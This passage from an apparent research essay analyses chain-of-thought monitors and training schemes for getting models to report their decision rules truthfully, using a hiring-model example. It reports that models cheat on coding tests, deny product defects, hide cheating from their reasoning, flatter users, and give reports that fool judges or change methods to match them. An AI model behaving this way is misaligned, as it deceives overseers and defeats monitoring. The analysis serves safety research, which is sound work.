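| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
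| | Cheats the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, customer support | Defects the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates shows that uncaught cheats fell from about 85% of solutions to 17%, and uncaught denials from 34% of the conversations about defective products to 2%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the coding result, because when the researchers rewarded length instead, until the reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats.

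They also repaired a model that had trained under a length penalty. Its score from a judge for complete and readable reasoning had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on difficult science questions. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

In the coding test, most of the improvement came from what the paper calls replacement, where the model switches to different reasoning and behaves differently as a result. The alternative is revelation, where the behaviour stays the same and the reasoning begins to expose it. Replacement is welcome when the behaviour is cheating, but it could move a hiring model off its target, because the penalty holds the outputs steady for each chain of thought but doesn't fix how often the model writes each chain. If one kind of reasoning leads to acceptance 80% of the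 time and another 20%, an even mix accepts half the applicants. Using the first kind 70% of the time raises that to 62%, even though the acceptance rate for each kind stays the same.

A more basic limitation here is that the formula compares chains written about the same applicant, whose group is the same in all of them. If the model applies its cut-off directly from the file, every chain leads to the same probability, and naming the group earns no reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by most of the same team, proved that a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning only if the reasoning carries information about the output, but that this doesn't guarantee a gain.

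### Scoring a set of answers together

The five methods check one answer at a time, or compare a few answers to closely related prompts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models are visible only across a larger set, and that developers should train on the set directly. A function φ scores how well a group of answers fit together, and training maximizes

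$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective and $y_i$ is the answer to prompt $x_i$. This has the same form as a quota regularizer, but φ can also compare what a model says about itself with what it does.

For a hiring model, one prompt could be the earlier question about how many more of 100 applicants it would accept from group A, and the others could be matched applications. If φ is the negative squared error, a model with a five-point gap scores −25 for answering "none" and 0 for answering "five".

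Training can improve this score by correcting the description, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing the decisions to match it, which they call self-alignment. Agreement between the description and the decisions doesn't show that either is desirable. The paper cites work in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter users.

### A screening model with equal acceptance rates

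Suppose a model accepts 30 of every 100 applicants from each of two groups because it passes group A at 70 points and group B at 60. It accepts an applicant from group B with 65 points. Each proposal would reward something different:

| Proposal | What would earn the reward | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions taught in advance | Imitating a text that credits the lower cut-off | A comparison with the same file under the other group |
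| Separate report | An admission that the decision broke an equal-standards rule, if the report lists one | A judge model |
| Counterfactual simulation | "65 points is enough in group B but not in group A" | A simulator's prediction and the model's actual decision |
| Changed weight updates | No particular statement, only a good decision | The grader of the decision |
| Information reward | Reasoning that makes this decision likelier than other reasoning about the same applicant would | The model's own probabilities |
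| Self-consistency | A correct estimate of the overall gap | Decisions on many matched files |

Counterfactual simulation comes closest to making the model state its rule, much as a developer could publish the cut-offs of the two-headed image network. But it depends on which details the researchers change. If the model equalised the rates with a bonus for a certain kind of school instead of using the group label, swapping the label would not change its answers. The simulator would then reward reasoning that denies any role for group membership, which would be true of the label but would leave out how the model met its target.

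A preference spread evenly over all applicants, like the earlier one with acceptance chances of 55% in group A and 50% in group B, is harder still. If chance decides each case separately, the model will accept only the group A version in 27.5% of matched pairs and only the group B version in 22.5%. Turpin's procedure would treat all these reversals as effects of the group label and teach the model to admit an influence in each, though most are due to chance. Even if the reasoning stated the preference exactly, a simulator could predict the decision on the other version little better than a coin flip. A judge who reads one file with its report cannot detect a five-point gap.

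Among these proposals, only self-consistency would directly reward a correct statement about the gap, and it needs a lot of data. With 100 matched pairs, the measured gap would typically be off by about 7 points, which is more than the gap itself. About 2,000 pairs would reduce the error to 1.6 points. A developer who scored the description on small batches would mostly reward the model for matching noise.

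### When the report becomes another target

A reward for reporting can also teach a model to produce whatever the checker accepts. In the simplest case, the model admits influence every time. In the earlier example, where group membership decides 5 of 100 applications, this model would report all five correctly but make 95 false claims. It would still earn full marks if the reward counted only admissions of real influence. Under Hase and Potts' score, it would get zero because it is wrong in all of the other 95 cases. A model that always denied influence would also get zero.

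A false report is more likely to satisfy a judge that can't check it. Barak and colleagues' argument requires honest reports to convince the judge more often than false ones. This is plausible for sentence lengths, which anyone can count once the report points to the violation. But a judge that sees only one application can't confirm that the cut-off would have been higher for the other group. If the judge accepts 60% of honest admissions and 90% of confident denials, training will favour the denials.

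The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, since this would favour both models that behave and models that misbehave and deny it. OpenAI's separate rewards are meant to prevent that. But a company that fears a discrimination suit has a reason to end that separation and penalise models for admitting that they used different cut-offs. That would recreate the pressure under which the model in Baker's experiment learned to cheat without writing about it.

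Checking reports against measured decisions makes it harder for a model to keep giving a false report, but the model could still change its method to fit the report. If training rewards "group membership made no difference" whenever swapping the label has no effect, the model can replace its separate cut-offs for each group with the school bonus. The acceptance rates stay equal, and the report is true for every swap the developer tests. To detect this, the developer would have to vary schools, addresses and other details that did not affect the reward, and compare the model's reports with the results.
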